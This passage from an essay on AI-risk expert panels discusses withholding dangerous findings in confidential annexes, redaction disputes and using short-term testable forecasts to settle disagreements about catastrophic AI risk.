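Some findings may be too dangerous to print. A member might estimate a 50% risk because of a specific way to make a weapon with an AI system's help. The panel can publish the number with a general description of the reason, and give governments the details in a confidential annex. It is harder to settle who decides what to withhold. When the Senate committee finished its report on the Iraq estimate, the CIA, which was the main target of the report's criticism, reportedly wanted to black out about half the text. After a month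 of argument with senators, it settled for 16%, according to the National Security Archive. An AI panel could let an outside security reviewer remove details, but the reviewer should have to mark each gap and should have no power over the numbers.

Forecasts about AI may take years to check, and some can never be checked properly. If the harm happens within ten years, the odds that the three pessimists were right rather than the twelve optimists rise 25-fold, because the pessimists gave it a 50% chance and the optimists 2%. If it doesn't happen, the odds shift only about twofold towards the optimists. Ten years without the harm would therefore be weak evidence of who was right, and a member could hold a badly mistaken view for a whole career without anyone being able to show it.

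Short-term forecasts would help. American intelligence standards expect analysts to name, where appropriate, the signs that would change their judgement, and panel members could do the same. Members who put the risk at 2% presumably also expect different things over the next year from those who put it at 50%. The two groups could agree on a few questions that will be answered within twelve months and on which their predictions differ, such as whether a new model with its safeguards switched off can complete a particular attack in simulation. The panel could then publish the results in its next annual report. If the groups couldn't find any such question, the minister would learn that evidence is unlikely to settle the dispute soon, and would have to decide without it.
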